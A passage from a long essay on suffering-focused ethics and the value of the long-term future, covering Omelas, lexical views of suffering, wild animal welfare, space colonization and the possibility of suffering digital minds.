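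### Omelas and the Very Repugnant Conclusion

The surveys don't settle how much weight to give suffering, so philosophers have turned to arguments, often starting from a story. In Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's joy depends on the misery of one child locked in a dark room. Tomasik argues in *Omelas and Space Colonization* that anyone who thinks Omelas should not exist has reason to reconsider supporting space colonization, because any realistic future will have far more suffering relative to happiness than Omelas does. One can object that future suffering is only a risk, which a good civilization might avoid. Tomasik replies that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either. He thinks severe suffering is awful in a way happiness cannot match, and that not existing harms no one.

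Mogensen doubts that the story supports a lexical view. We can condemn the citizens for using the child as a means to their own happiness without denying that their happiness outweighs her misery. Leaving the city doesn't help her, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit than as an attempt to improve the world. Mogensen also imagines a case in which the child suffers in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her, but rescuing her would destroy it. In that case, he no longer has the intuition that the happiness isn't worth it. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that he still has the intuition after such changes, so the case for lexical views rests on an intuition that careful readers don't all share.

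DiGiovanni's argument starts from a problem for the symmetric view. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. In the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the larger population also includes people in torment. Compare two worlds:

- World A has ten billion people, all at +100 and free of suffering.
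- World B has a trillion people at −100 and a much larger number at +0.01.

World A is worth 10¹². On the symmetric view, World B is better once it has more than 1.01 × 10¹⁶ people at +0.01, because their tiny pleasures then outweigh the torment and World A's bliss combined. DiGiovanni admits that merely giving suffering more weight doesn't avoid this result. With a weight of 10 on suffering, World B needs about 10¹⁷ barely happy people, and one can imagine any number of them.

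He therefore proposes the Perfection Dominance Principle. Under this principle, a world where nobody suffers and everybody is arbitrarily happy is no worse than any world where arbitrarily many beings experience only arbitrarily great suffering, whoever else lives in the second world. He thinks the average future may resemble a milder version of World B, with astronomically many miserable lives among a larger number that are neutral or good, and that a reasonable group of moral views would not accept such a future in exchange for a utopia elsewhere.

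The principle applies to more than the worlds that make the Very Repugnant Conclusion repugnant. Suppose World B's other inhabitants were all at +100, with a thousand of them for every person in torment. The principle implies that this world is no better than World A. That is much less obvious, and this version of World B is closer to what optimists expect, since they hope for ecstatic lives rather than vast numbers of barely good ones. DiGiovanni anticipates the objection that only intense happiness can outweigh intense suffering. He replies that World B could then be filled with lives in which intense happiness only slightly exceeds intense suffering, and the symmetric view would again rank it above World A. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that ecstatic lives without suffering can never outweigh torment elsewhere.

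The principle also compares two populated worlds, so it does not imply that World B is worse than an empty universe. The case against survival needs the further judgment that no utopia can make up for the victims. DiGiovanni recognizes that suffering-focused views face serious problems of their own. He cites a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showing that five principles, each very hard to deny, are inconsistent. Symmetric views and strongly suffering-focused ones each give up a different principle. DiGiovanni concludes that people should be very uncertain which to accept. This raises the separate problem of how to act under such uncertainty.

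### Objections to a threshold

Critics often argue that suffering-focused intuitions come from scope neglect, the failure to grasp very large numbers. They say that if people could imagine 10³⁵ happy lives as vividly as one tortured child, they would see that the happiness outweighs the suffering. Tomasik reacted this way when he first read Le Guin's story in 2006.

DiGiovanni accepts that this gives some reason for doubt, but he thinks biases distort symmetric intuitions too. Evolution favors creatures that find life worth the suffering, whether or not it is. People are reluctant to voice conclusions that make them sound ungrateful or gloomy. When they accept suffering for some good, that good often prevents other suffering, so their choice shows little about the value of happiness itself. Scope neglect also affects both sides, since nobody can imagine 10²⁵ miserable lives either. The objection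 is strongest where happy lives vastly outnumber unhappy ones, but it cannot refute someone who has a reason for holding that numbers are irrelevant here.

Lexical views face a more precise difficulty because they need a threshold. A series of hour-long experiences could run from the pain of a hangnail to severe torture, with each hour only slightly worse than the one before. On a lexical view, enough happiness can outweigh the hangnail, but no amount can outweigh the torture. So somewhere in the series, there must be an hour of pain that happiness can outweigh, followed by an hour of slightly worse pain that no amount of happiness can.

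In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp answers with the example of baldness. People can tell a bald head from a hairy one, although nobody can say which lost hair makes the difference. Crisp argues that people can likewise know that torture is agonizing and a hangnail is not, even if they cannot locate the boundary. The analogy explains why people cannot find the threshold, but it does less to explain why so much should depend on it, since it matters little whether a borderline head counts as bald.

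DiGiovanni compares the series with a puzzle about risk. A devil at your deathbed offers you a vastly longer life in return for a slightly smaller chance of survival, and keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks good by itself, but accepting them all makes your death almost certain. To avoid that result, you must reject one of the trades, and DiGiovanni argues that the case for stopping at a threshold of suffering has the same form. The comparison only helps with people who would refuse the devil at some point. It also creates a difficulty for lexical views, because letting a one-in-a-billion chance of torture outweigh every possible good already gives enormous weight to a tiny probability.

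In the pinprick problem, if enough total suffering makes a world unacceptable, then a large enough population of blissful people who each feel one pinprick might make a world unacceptable too. DiGiovanni points out that any view on which small amounts always add up has implausible implications of this kind. On the symmetric view, for example, enough brief flickers of slight pleasure could outweigh any amount of torture. He also denies that his own view has the pinprick implication. If happiness can outweigh any suffering below a certain intensity, then it can outweigh pinpricks, however many there are. This solves the pinprick problem but relies on an intensity threshold, which the series argument is meant to rule out.

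### Crisp's hour of torture

Crisp sets the threshold at one hour of torture by electric shock, which he thinks one can reasonably judge to be so bad that no amount of happiness could outweigh it. His case for pessimism rests on this judgment. Pessimism is his name for the view that it would be good overall if an asteroid instantly destroyed all sentient life on Earth and prevented it from evolving again. He extends the judgment to achievement, friendship, knowledge and beauty, so adding these goods to the balance would not weaken his case.

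One challenge is to spread the hour of torture across a very long and happy life, as 3,600 single seconds far apart. Choosing immediate death over that life seems a mistake, even to someone who would choose death over a life that began with the full hour. If both lives contain the same suffering, perhaps the full hour only seems impossible to outweigh because people focus on it and forget what comes afterwards. Crisp replies that people may instead underestimate how bad the scattered seconds are when added together. He also argues that dread and humiliation are part of torture and take time to develop, so one has to imagine a longer episode to understand how bad torture is. The second reply is stronger because it gives a reason to think that the isolated seconds contain less suffering than the full hour.

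Crisp adds that most people who make these judgments have never experienced torture. Those who have may be unable to remember it properly. The writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered severe pain from a tumor, reported that once the pain passed she could recall that it had happened but not how it felt. Crisp suggests that torture survivors would be more likely than other people to accept his view, but he has no data, and someone being tortured may be a poor judge of what future happiness is worth.

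He argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or suspended judgment, but leaves open which is correct. In a footnote he allows that an experience might be so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering, and that optimism based on such an experience would be no less reasonable than his pessimism. Someone who accepts both possibilities can't reach a verdict on the asteroid until they decide which applies.

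How often suffering crosses the threshold also depends on whether the threshold applies to single episodes or whole lives. Crisp's hour of torture already happens to people today, so on his pessimist's view the present world contains suffering that nothing can outweigh, and a future with humans in it almost certainly will too. A threshold for whole lives could be crossed far less often, because someone may suffer an hour of torture and still have a life worth living.

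### A lexical view from ordinary premises

*The Weight of Suffering* (Mogensen 2022; published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2024) applies the threshold to whole lives and derives a lexical view without appealing to it directly. The argument rests mainly on two premises that many people find plausible. The torture premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The outweighing premise is that adding any number of good lives to a world makes it worse overall if enough lives not worth living are added with them, even ones that are only barely bad.

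Mogensen also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that a ranking does not depend on people the choice does not affect. The proof then takes four steps.

1. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number k of barely bad lives. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than 2k barely bad ones, three no worse than 3k, and so on without end, which contradicts the torture premise. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones.
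2. Take any crowd of good lives. By the outweighing premise, adding the crowd together with enough barely bad lives makes the world worse.
3. Replace those barely bad lives with one tortured life. By step 1, the result is worse still.
4. Adding the crowd and one tortured life therefore makes the world worse, however large and happy the crowd is.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. He thinks its most serious problem is that it appears to make extinction desirable, an objection also raised against stricter forms of negative utilitarianism. He suggests two ways to soften the problem. The threshold might be a level of misery so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever live a life that bad. There may also be strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how outcomes are ranked, since a ranking alone doesn't settle what people should do.

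Giving up comparability helps little. Without it, the proof shows only that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. But Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. With that many, the expected number of tortured lives stays below ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life is less than one in 10¹⁸. Giving up the assumption about unaffected people has the odd implication that whether to have children could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Bergström's view, on which extra happy people matter less when there are already many, has this problem.

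Someone who rejects the torture premise will most naturally accept that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony are better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Many philosophers, though not all, find this as repugnant as Parfit's original conclusion.

One can reject the outweighing premise by giving each life two scores, one for deeply important things, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for minor pleasures and pains. One then compares populations by the deep score and uses the minor score only to break ties. Barely bad lives have a deep score of zero, so no number of them can outweigh one deeply good life. Tortured lives have a negative deep score, but enough deeply good lives can offset it. On this view, survival can be good even if some people suffer terribly.

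Mogensen thinks that whether the world is good today may also depend on the outweighing premise. Most creatures with welfare are animals, many of which die soon after birth, and their lives may be slightly worse than nothing. If the premise is true, there could easily be enough of these lives to make the world bad on balance. Otherwise, slightly bad animal lives cannot outweigh the best human ones, and a pessimist has to show that many animals' lives are much worse than slightly bad.

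## Wild animals on Earth and on other planets

Wild animals vastly outnumber people, so how bad their lives are could decide whether the future is net positive. Using Tomasik's estimates, Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that for each human there are about 10,000 vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. With eight billion people alive, that makes about 10¹⁴ vertebrates and 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ insects and spiders.

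Wild animals affect the value of both human survival and human extinction. If humanity dies out but wild animals live on, their welfare is part of Ve, the value of a world without people. If humanity survives, people may shrink wild populations, improve animals' lives or take animals to other planets. *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015) warns that our descendants could use advanced technology to relieve wild animals' suffering or could inadvertently multiply it. If the average wild life is bad, humanity does good by shrinking wild populations or improving animals' lives, and harm by spreading wild populations. If the average wild life is good, the effects of shrinking and spreading populations are reversed.

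### Short lives and early deaths

The usual case for pessimism about wild animals' lives begins with reproduction. In a stable population, each parent has on average one offspring that survives to reproduce. In a species with 2,000 young per parent, the other 1,999 die before reproducing. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper, lists starvation, thirst, parasites, viruses and injuries among the usual causes. If dying hurts, and the young have little time to enjoy anything first, the typical life in such a species contains more suffering than happiness.

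Natural selection may also have made pain more intense than pleasure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit the researcher Carl Shulman with two arguments for this. First, a single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them as much, so selection would favor a stronger signal to avoid injury. Second, animals cut painful events short and prolong pleasant ones, so pain has to be more intense to produce as much learning in less time.

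In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered what looked like a proof that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature. His model treats feelings as incentives. Animals that succeed in reproducing feel enjoyment, animals that fail feel suffering, and selection favors a large gap between the two. But feelings use up resources, and each extra unit of resources buys less feeling than the last. Suppose there are n failures for every success. If x is the cost of a success's enjoyment, y is the cost of a failure's suffering, and f gives the amount of feeling that a cost produces, then selection maximizes

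f(x) + f(y), subject to x + ny = M,

where M is a fixed budget. Intense suffering is expensive when failure is common, because n animals pay for it. At the best allocation, the last unit spent on suffering must therefore bring n times as much feeling as the last unit spent on enjoyment, or f′(y) = n f′(x). Since f flattens as costs rise, y is smaller than x whenever n is greater than 1. Each failure then suffers less than each success enjoys, but there are more failures.

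Ng concluded that total suffering would exceed total enjoyment because the animals that suffer outnumber those that enjoy their lives. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the proof. Total suffering is nf(y) and total enjoyment is f(x). Replacing n with f′(y)/f′(x) shows that suffering is greater when f(y)f′(y) exceeds f(x)f′(x). Because f times f′ is half the slope of f², this holds if f² flattens as costs rise, which is a stricter condition than Ng's requirement that f itself flattens.

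The three functions below all flatten, so all of them meet Ng's original condition. The results are for 100 failures per success.

| Feeling grows with | Suffering of one failure, relative to enjoyment of one success | Total suffering, relative to total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| The cube root of the cost | 1/10 | 10 |
| The square root of the cost | 1/100 | 1 |
| The cost to the power of two-thirds | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |

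Nobody knows which curve, if any, describes real animals. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve and found that a higher failure rate could raise or lower average welfare, depending on the budget M. With that curve, the balance leans further toward suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

In a talk about the paper, Groff stressed that the correction doesn't show that enjoyment predominates. The correction also doesn't refute the simpler argument Ng gave alongside his proof, that most young animals die soon after birth. It does weaken that argument somewhat, because the corrected model suggests that each death should be milder where 99 of 100 young die than where only 50 do. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, rejects this inference from frequent suffering to mild suffering. One reason to doubt it is that a hatchling that dies has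 much the same nervous system as a sibling that survives. If strong pain helps the survivor avoid injury, the hatchlings that die may feel it too, although it doesn't help them.

In response to Groff's talk, the biologist Michelle Graham pointed out that evolution seldom optimizes one trait at a time. The human backbone, for instance, is poorly suited to walking upright because it comes from ancestors that lived in trees. She also said that there is almost no data to test such models against. Gloor quotes Groff agreeing that arguments of this kind deserve little weight. On this evidence, the model gives no reason to expect either a positive or a negative balance.

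### The case that wild lives are good

The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that pessimists have assumed their conclusion without enough evidence. Veit (2025), in *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, restates their position that the data neither support the common view that wild animals lead lives of terrible suffering nor show that their lives are wonderful.

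Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives* summarizes the arguments that wild animals can have good lives. Many predators kill quickly, and shock may numb an injured animal so that it can escape. Animals may also spend long stretches playing, courting, exploring and feeding. Hunger is unpleasant, but eating relieves it and foraging may be enjoyable. Prey animals probably don't live in constant fear, because constant stress would not help them survive. Even animals that die young may have enjoyed some of their lives, and the pleasure of a few long-lived survivors might outweigh the suffering of the rest.

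Whether a survivor's pleasure can outweigh its siblings' suffering depends on numbers that nobody has for most species. Suppose 1,999 of 2,000 young die after an hour of suffering each, and the last one lives for two years. The suffering of those that die adds up to 1,999 hours, or about 11% of the survivor's life. If the survivor's pleasant hours exceed its unpleasant ones by more than 1,999, and all the feelings are equally intense, the family is better off than if it had never existed. But if the hour of dying is ten times as intense as ordinary pleasure, even two years of unbroken pleasure would not be enough. The balance would improve if most of the young died before they could feel anything.

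The argument about fear is plausible, but selection favors reproduction whether or not the animal is happy, and a lasting disposition to fear may lengthen an animal's life. Veit thinks that an animal chased whenever it leaves its burrow may fall into a state like human depression, and that staying inside may help it survive. He says that emotional suffering could help a species reproduce even if it outweighed all the pleasure in its members' lives.

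Existing research also covers animal suffering more than animal enjoyment. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, quotes a review that found a bias in animal welfare science toward negative experiences. The scarcity of evidence for animal happiness may therefore partly reflect what scientists have chosen to study.

People also weigh suffering differently, so better data would not settle the matter for everyone. Someone with a lexical view only needs to know whether nature contains suffering beyond the threshold, which it very probably does if the threshold applies to single episodes.

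### Insects

Insects and spiders make up nearly all the animals in these estimates, so much of the case for a bad average depends on whether they can suffer. Veit's list of animals that researchers consider very likely to have subjective experience includes mammals, birds, fish, crabs and octopuses, but not insects. He does cite a 2011 experiment by Melissa Bateson and colleagues, *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, which suggests that stress may make bees more likely to treat an ambiguous signal as bad news. Anxious people respond similarly, but this is weak evidence that bees feel anything.

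Veit thinks uncertainty about distantly related animals is no reason to ignore their possible suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give figures of 10,000 to a million insects and spiders for each vertebrate. If they had only a 1% chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient ones would still be 100 to 10,000 per vertebrate. But sentient insects might feel much less than vertebrates do, and their lives might not be bad. Graham notes that most ants never reproduce, since only the queens do, so the link between failing to reproduce and living badly is less convincing for them.

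If insects feel nothing, the pessimistic case rests mostly on fish and other small vertebrates. Many of these also have far more young than can survive, so the argument from early death still applies, but to far fewer animals.

### Ways of spreading nature

If wild animals' lives are bad on average, the danger on an astronomical scale is that a surviving humanity will create more of them beyond Earth. One way is terraforming, or altering a planet so that Earth's organisms can live there. *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (Tomasik, 2014) describes a plan for Mars that would begin with microbes able to survive extreme conditions, then add plants and perhaps eventually animals. Each stage would benefit colonists. A thicker atmosphere would shield them from cosmic rays and reduce their need for pressure suits, and a self-sustaining settlement would need fewer imports from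 Earth. But Tomasik quotes the terraforming researcher Martyn Fogg as saying that a Mars with animals is "likely to remain a distant, although not impossible" feat.

Directed panspermia means deliberately sending life to lifeless planets. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed in 1973 that life on Earth might have begun this way. They calculated that a rocket traveling at a thousandth of the speed of light could cross the necessary distance within 100 million years, and thought frozen bacteria could plausibly survive the trip. Sending mice or people would be much harder. Some people want humanity to seed other planets. The chemist Michael Mautner proposes maximizing the total mass of living things multiplied by how long they last, although he also cares about the quality of life. The physicist Claudius Gros defends his seeding plan, the Genesis Project, by arguing that life is beautiful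 and deserves a chance to flourish.

*Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* argues that only values independent of human wellbeing could justify a mission to seed another planet with life, since nobody alive at the launch would see the result. It focuses especially on the possibility that sentient animals evolve there. That could take billions of years, as it did on Earth, and the planet might never get beyond microbes. If animals did evolve, *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that there is no reason to expect them to suffer less than Earth's animals do. Natural selection would again favor creatures that avoid danger, and pain is an effective way to make them do so. However, this prediction rests on a theory of how selection works and on one known case, Earth.

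People could also live in enclosed habitats such as O'Neill cylinders, which are large rotating structures in space. A commenter on *Wild animal welfare in the far future* guessed that terraforming will be rare because such habitats are easier to build. The builders would choose which species to bring, so there could be very little wildlife if they bring only crops, or a great deal if they plant forests with insects and birds.

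Tomasik worries about spreading nature because many more planets may be able to support life than already have it, and because small capsules of microbes are easier to send than machines that could look after animals. But he has serious doubts about how likely or important this is. Most people might not support seeding other planets. Terraforming would take at least thousands of years, whereas he expected human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most. Digital minds also don't need a breathable atmosphere. In a 2019 comment on *A vision for anthropocentrism to supplant wild animal suffering*, he called terraforming and directed panspermia, if they happen at all, relatively brief preludes to a much longer artificial future. He said he discusses them largely because they sound less speculative than alternatives such as simulations of nature.

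The technical feasibility of terraforming is disputed. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* cites scientists who advocate it, as well as work from 2018 and 2025 that questions whether it is possible.

### Extrapolating today's world

Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered a civilization like today's spreading through space with its people, farms and wildlife. They expected fewer animals per person than now, even if colonists took wildlife to other planets. In their model, the outcome had a positive expected value when they weighted each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, but a negative one when they used the square root of that number.

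The square root changes the sign because it shrinks large differences. A human has roughly a million times as many neurons as a small insect, so one person counts as much as a million insects if lives are weighted by neuron count, but only as much as a thousand if they are weighted by its square root. In the simplified example below, which is not their model, every human life is worth +1 and every insect life is worth −1 before weighting.

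| Insects per human | Total per human, weighted by neurons | Total per human, weighted by square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.9999 | +0.9 |
| 10,000 | +0.99 | −9 |
| 100 million | −99 | −99,999 |

The choice of weight changes whether the total is positive or negative only when there are between a thousand and a million insects per human. Estimates of today's ratio start at 100 million, which makes the total negative under either weighting. In this example, the optimistic result therefore requires a future with far fewer insects per person, or insects whose lives are much less bad than human lives are good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that different assumptions about insect numbers, insect welfare or the chance that people will improve wild animals' lives could reverse their result again.

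There is little evidence for either weighting. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use neuron count as a stand-in for how conscious an animal is, or for how confident one can be that it is conscious. They mention brain mass and mental abilities as other possible measures. Weighting by neurons will badly understate insect suffering if a small brain can produce intense pain, but any positive weight overstates it if insects are not conscious.

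Farmed animals have less effect on the total because there are fewer of them. About 3 to 4 farmed land animals and 13 farmed fish are alive for each human. Suppose there are four land animals, each with 1/400 as many neurons as a human, and that each fish has 1/10,000 as many. Weighted by neuron count, these animals together count as about 0.01 of a human, so their lives would have to be about 90 times as bad as a human life is good to cancel out its value. Weighted by the square root of neuron count, they count as 0.33 of a human, and their lives would have to be three times as bad. If every animal counted as much as a human, they would outweigh people 17 to 1.

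Many of these animals probably have bad lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where the average life is probably worse than nothing. Some broiler chickens may be in pain for their last two weeks because their joints can't support their weight. The evidence differs by species, though, and experts disagree. The book *Compassion by the Pound* rates the lives of caged hens and pigs as negative but those of beef cattle, dairy cows and broiler chickens as positive.

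Farming ends if humanity dies out, so the existence of future farmed animals, unlike that of wild animals, depends almost entirely on human survival. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think farming is more likely than not to shrink substantially or stop as plant-based and laboratory-grown meat become cheaper and moral concern for animals grows, though they note that neither change is certain and that meat consumption per person had been rising for more than fifty years. Factory farming may be better evidence of human indifference than of what colonists will eat.

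### A million living planets

DiGiovanni uses a different calculation to show how spreading wildlife could outweigh any good that humans do for wild animals on Earth. He supposes that survival brings only a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, of a future with wildlife on a million Earth-sized planets, or with an equivalent amount of simulated wildlife. In expectation, that is

0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 Earth of wildlife.

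He concludes that survival would mean more expected wild animal suffering than extinction would. But one Earth is also roughly the amount of wildlife that would remain if humans vanished and left nature alone. The conclusion therefore depends on what survivors do to nature on Earth. If they leave a fraction h of its suffering in place, the comparison is

- with survival: h + 1 Earths of suffering
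- with extinction: 1 Earth of suffering.

On these figures, survival is worse for wild animals than extinction unless people remove all wild-animal suffering on Earth, in which case the two outcomes are equal. With 100,000 planets instead of a million, the expected added suffering is a tenth of Earth's, so the outcomes are equal if people remove a tenth of the suffering on Earth. In general, if p is the chance of spreading wildlife and N is the number of planets, survival is worse whenever pN is greater than 1 − h, the share of suffering removed on Earth.

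People can remove at most one Earth's worth of suffering from Earth, but N could be more than a million. If N is large enough, even a tiny chance of spreading nature to other planets can outweigh the benefit of helping animals on Earth. (Helping animals on planets that already have them, if there are any, would raise the limit on how much suffering people can remove.) The result therefore depends on the guesses for p and N, and DiGiovanni derives neither from evidence. If Tomasik is right that colonization will be mostly digital, the chance of a million biological Earths could be far lower than one in a million. DiGiovanni also thinks that colonization is more likely to create simulated wildlife than biological wildlife.

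The formula also assumes that each new planet would contain as much suffering as Earth, for about as long. A planet with only microbes would add no suffering. If wild lives are good on balance, the same calculation, with happiness in place of suffering, becomes an argument for spreading nature and against removing wildlife from Earth.

### What survivors might do to nature on Earth

So far, humanity has affected wild animals mainly by reducing their numbers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe habitat loss as a lasting reduction and expect it to continue as the human population grows. People also kill many wild animals directly, but most wild animals live so briefly that habitat loss probably prevents many more lives than hunting ends. The effects of habitat loss on aquatic life are less clear. If wild animals' lives are bad on average, habitat loss reduces h, although conservationists would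 regard it as a harm. If survivors kept the wild population a fifth smaller than it would be without them, the benefit would equal 0.2 Earths. A one-in-five-million chance of filling a million planets with wildlife would cancel it.

People might also learn to improve animals' lives without reducing their numbers, as they already do by vaccinating wild animals against rabies. A more ambitious suggestion is to use drugs or genetic engineering to remove the capacity to suffer. Veit reports that the philosopher Kyle Johannsen doubts anyone could do this without also weakening an animal's pleasures. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests reducing some populations to a density at which the remaining animals do better, which could help even if nobody knows whether the average life is good.

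Because of these possibilities, DiGiovanni considers wild animals one of the strongest reasons for someone who prioritizes reducing suffering to want humanity to survive. But he doubts that people will help wild animals by default. Conservationists will resist further loss of habitat, and governments may protect or expand forests to store carbon. Even among people who give up meat for ethical reasons, many object to intervening in nature. Ending factory farming may only require a convenient substitute for meat, but helping wild animals would require a large coordinated project that few people currently support.

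No one yet knows how to carry out such a project safely. Wild Animal Initiative's *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026) says that managing ecosystems for the welfare of all their sentient animals is a new idea with little historical data behind it, and warns that helping one species may have unexpected effects on others. Faunalytics accepts vaccination, rescue and feeding after disasters, but advises against removing predators or parasites until people know much more about wild animals' lives. *Why I No Longer Prioritize Wild Animal Welfare* tentatively concludes that efforts to help farmed animals look more cost-effective for the next ten years. A civilization that lasts for millions of years would have much longer to learn, so today's ignorance is only weak evidence about what it could eventually do.

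A person can consistently oppose spreading nature to other planets without supporting its destruction on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* compares this to thinking it wrong to conceive a child one intends to abandon, without thinking it right to kill orphans. The comparison works for people who see a moral difference between killing animals and declining to create them. It works less well for someone who judges policies only by their effects on total welfare and thinks wild lives are bad, because that person has a reason to welcome habitat loss. If conservationists instead restored all the lost habitat, h would return to about 1, and survivors would have to improve animals' lives to offset even a small expected spread of wildlife to other planets.

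## Simulated and other artificial minds

Wildlife on a planet can use only the sunlight that reaches it, but computers arranged around a star could use nearly all of the star's light. Tomasik suggests that a civilization might be able to turn close to 100% of planets into computers that simulate suffering animals, whereas only some planets could support real animals.

Digital minds would make the future net negative only if they can have experiences, someone runs them in vast numbers, their suffering outweighs whatever happiness the future holds, and nobody prevents it. Claim A, that survival makes astronomical suffering more likely, does not require suffering to outweigh happiness. If there are enough minds, even a tiny share of bad experiences would add up to astronomical suffering.

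### The energy of a star

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Photosynthesis, which feeds nearly all life on Earth, captures roughly 10¹⁴ watts, so living things use about one part in four trillion of the Sun's output. Shulman (2012) points out in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that animals' nervous systems use even less.

If a watt used to run minds produces as much experience as a watt used by living things, a civilization that used 1% of the Sun's output to run minds would hold as much experience as 38 billion Earths. If only a billionth of that energy went into suffering, it would still equal the energy used by all living things on 38 Earths. Replaying the past also seems to take little energy on this assumption. At today's rate, life on Earth would have used about as much energy over the last 500 million years as the Sun gives off in 70 minutes.

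The assumption that computers and living things need equal energy to produce the same amount of experience is crude. Plants and microbes use most of life's energy and probably feel nothing, so computers that ran only minds might produce far more experience per watt. Shulman expects very efficient computers to run copies of animal nervous systems using much less energy than the animals need. But nobody knows how much energy a computer would need to produce experience, or whether it could produce any. Computers running on 1% of the Sun's output would have to be 38 billion times less efficient than life on Earth to produce only as much experience as life on Earth does.

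Another way to check the scale is to use the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. At the same efficiency, 1% of the Sun's output could run 1.9 × 10²³ human-like minds, or about 24 trillion for every person alive today.

### Whether a computer can feel anything

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025, about computer systems with subjective experience. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The survey covered only systems that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human.

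The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them. The median estimate of the chance that they will be created was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Many participants thought digital minds possible because they believed that experience depends on how a brain works rather than what it is made of. In one thought experiment used to support this belief, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. The person would behave and talk as before. If experience required living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish along the way, while the person continued to describe vivid colors and sharp pains. Skeptics reply that experience may still need a biological basis, or that no computation is enough to produce it.

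Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it applies only to machines that reproduce the workings of a brain in fine detail. It gives good reason to expect experience in accurate simulations of people and animals, but only weak reason to expect it in software that schedules deliveries. Participants likewise thought brain simulations were most likely to be capable of experience, though they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems, which learn from data instead of copying a brain.

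The 73% estimate probably understates the chance of digital minds if humanity survives. Participants most often mentioned an earlier catastrophe as the obstacle to creating digital minds by a given date. If such a catastrophe has a 15% chance and always prevents digital minds, a 73% overall chance of digital minds implies a chance of about 86% without a catastrophe.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Researchers on digital minds gave a median chance of 50.5% for digital minds by 2040, AI specialists gave 50%, and the other academics gave 35%, but the seven forecasters gave only 15%.

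Caviola and Saad also asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how soon all digital minds together would have the same capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. The last column below, which is not from the survey, is based on an assumed 20 watts for each human matched.

| Humans matched | Median estimate | Mean estimate, without "never" answers | Power needed |
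|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years | 20 kilowatts |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years | 20 megawatts |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years | 20 gigawatts |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years | 20 terawatts |

Twenty terawatts is about humanity's total power use today, so the median estimate of ten years requires either a huge expansion of energy supply or minds much more efficient than brains. One argument from the survey was that a trillion minds would need only 10²⁷ operations per second, at 10¹⁵ per brain. On this argument, that much effective computing power may already be available when the first digital mind appears, because the raw computing power used to train AI systems had been growing 4.6-fold each year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. But an algorithm that trains an AI system with less computation does not necessarily reduce the computation needed for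 experience. The means are far higher than the medians because a few participants expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years.

Whether present AI systems are sentient is unsettled. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 4.5% chance that digital minds would exist by 2025. Some thought nobody could rule out that they already did, while others thought current models were not close. Developers have since released much more capable systems, but participants disagreed about whether capability is evidence of consciousness. Some believed that enough intelligence brings consciousness by default. Others cited current systems as examples of intelligence without consciousness, but this assumes that those systems are not conscious. Participants also expected some systems to claim experiences they lack and others to deny experiences they have, so a system's own statements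 don't settle the question. Caviola and Saad add that the AI developer Anthropic had begun assessing the welfare of its models, but this precaution is not evidence that the models feel anything.

### Simulated nature and simulated history

If digital minds can suffer, how much they suffer will depend partly on why people or machines run them. Tomasik imagines two kinds of research that would cause such suffering. A superintelligence might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to estimate what sorts of aliens exist, and scientists might explore the range of possible minds by simulating creatures that never existed.

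Scientists could do much of this research without simulating minds. They can study how populations grow and shrink using equations for births and deaths, but studying how minds evolve may require simulated animals with working brains, and those animals may feel pain. If so, the simulation would reproduce whatever is bad about real wild lives, including the deaths of most of the young. The program could still stop running an animal's brain once its death was certain, and use a simple script for its last movements.

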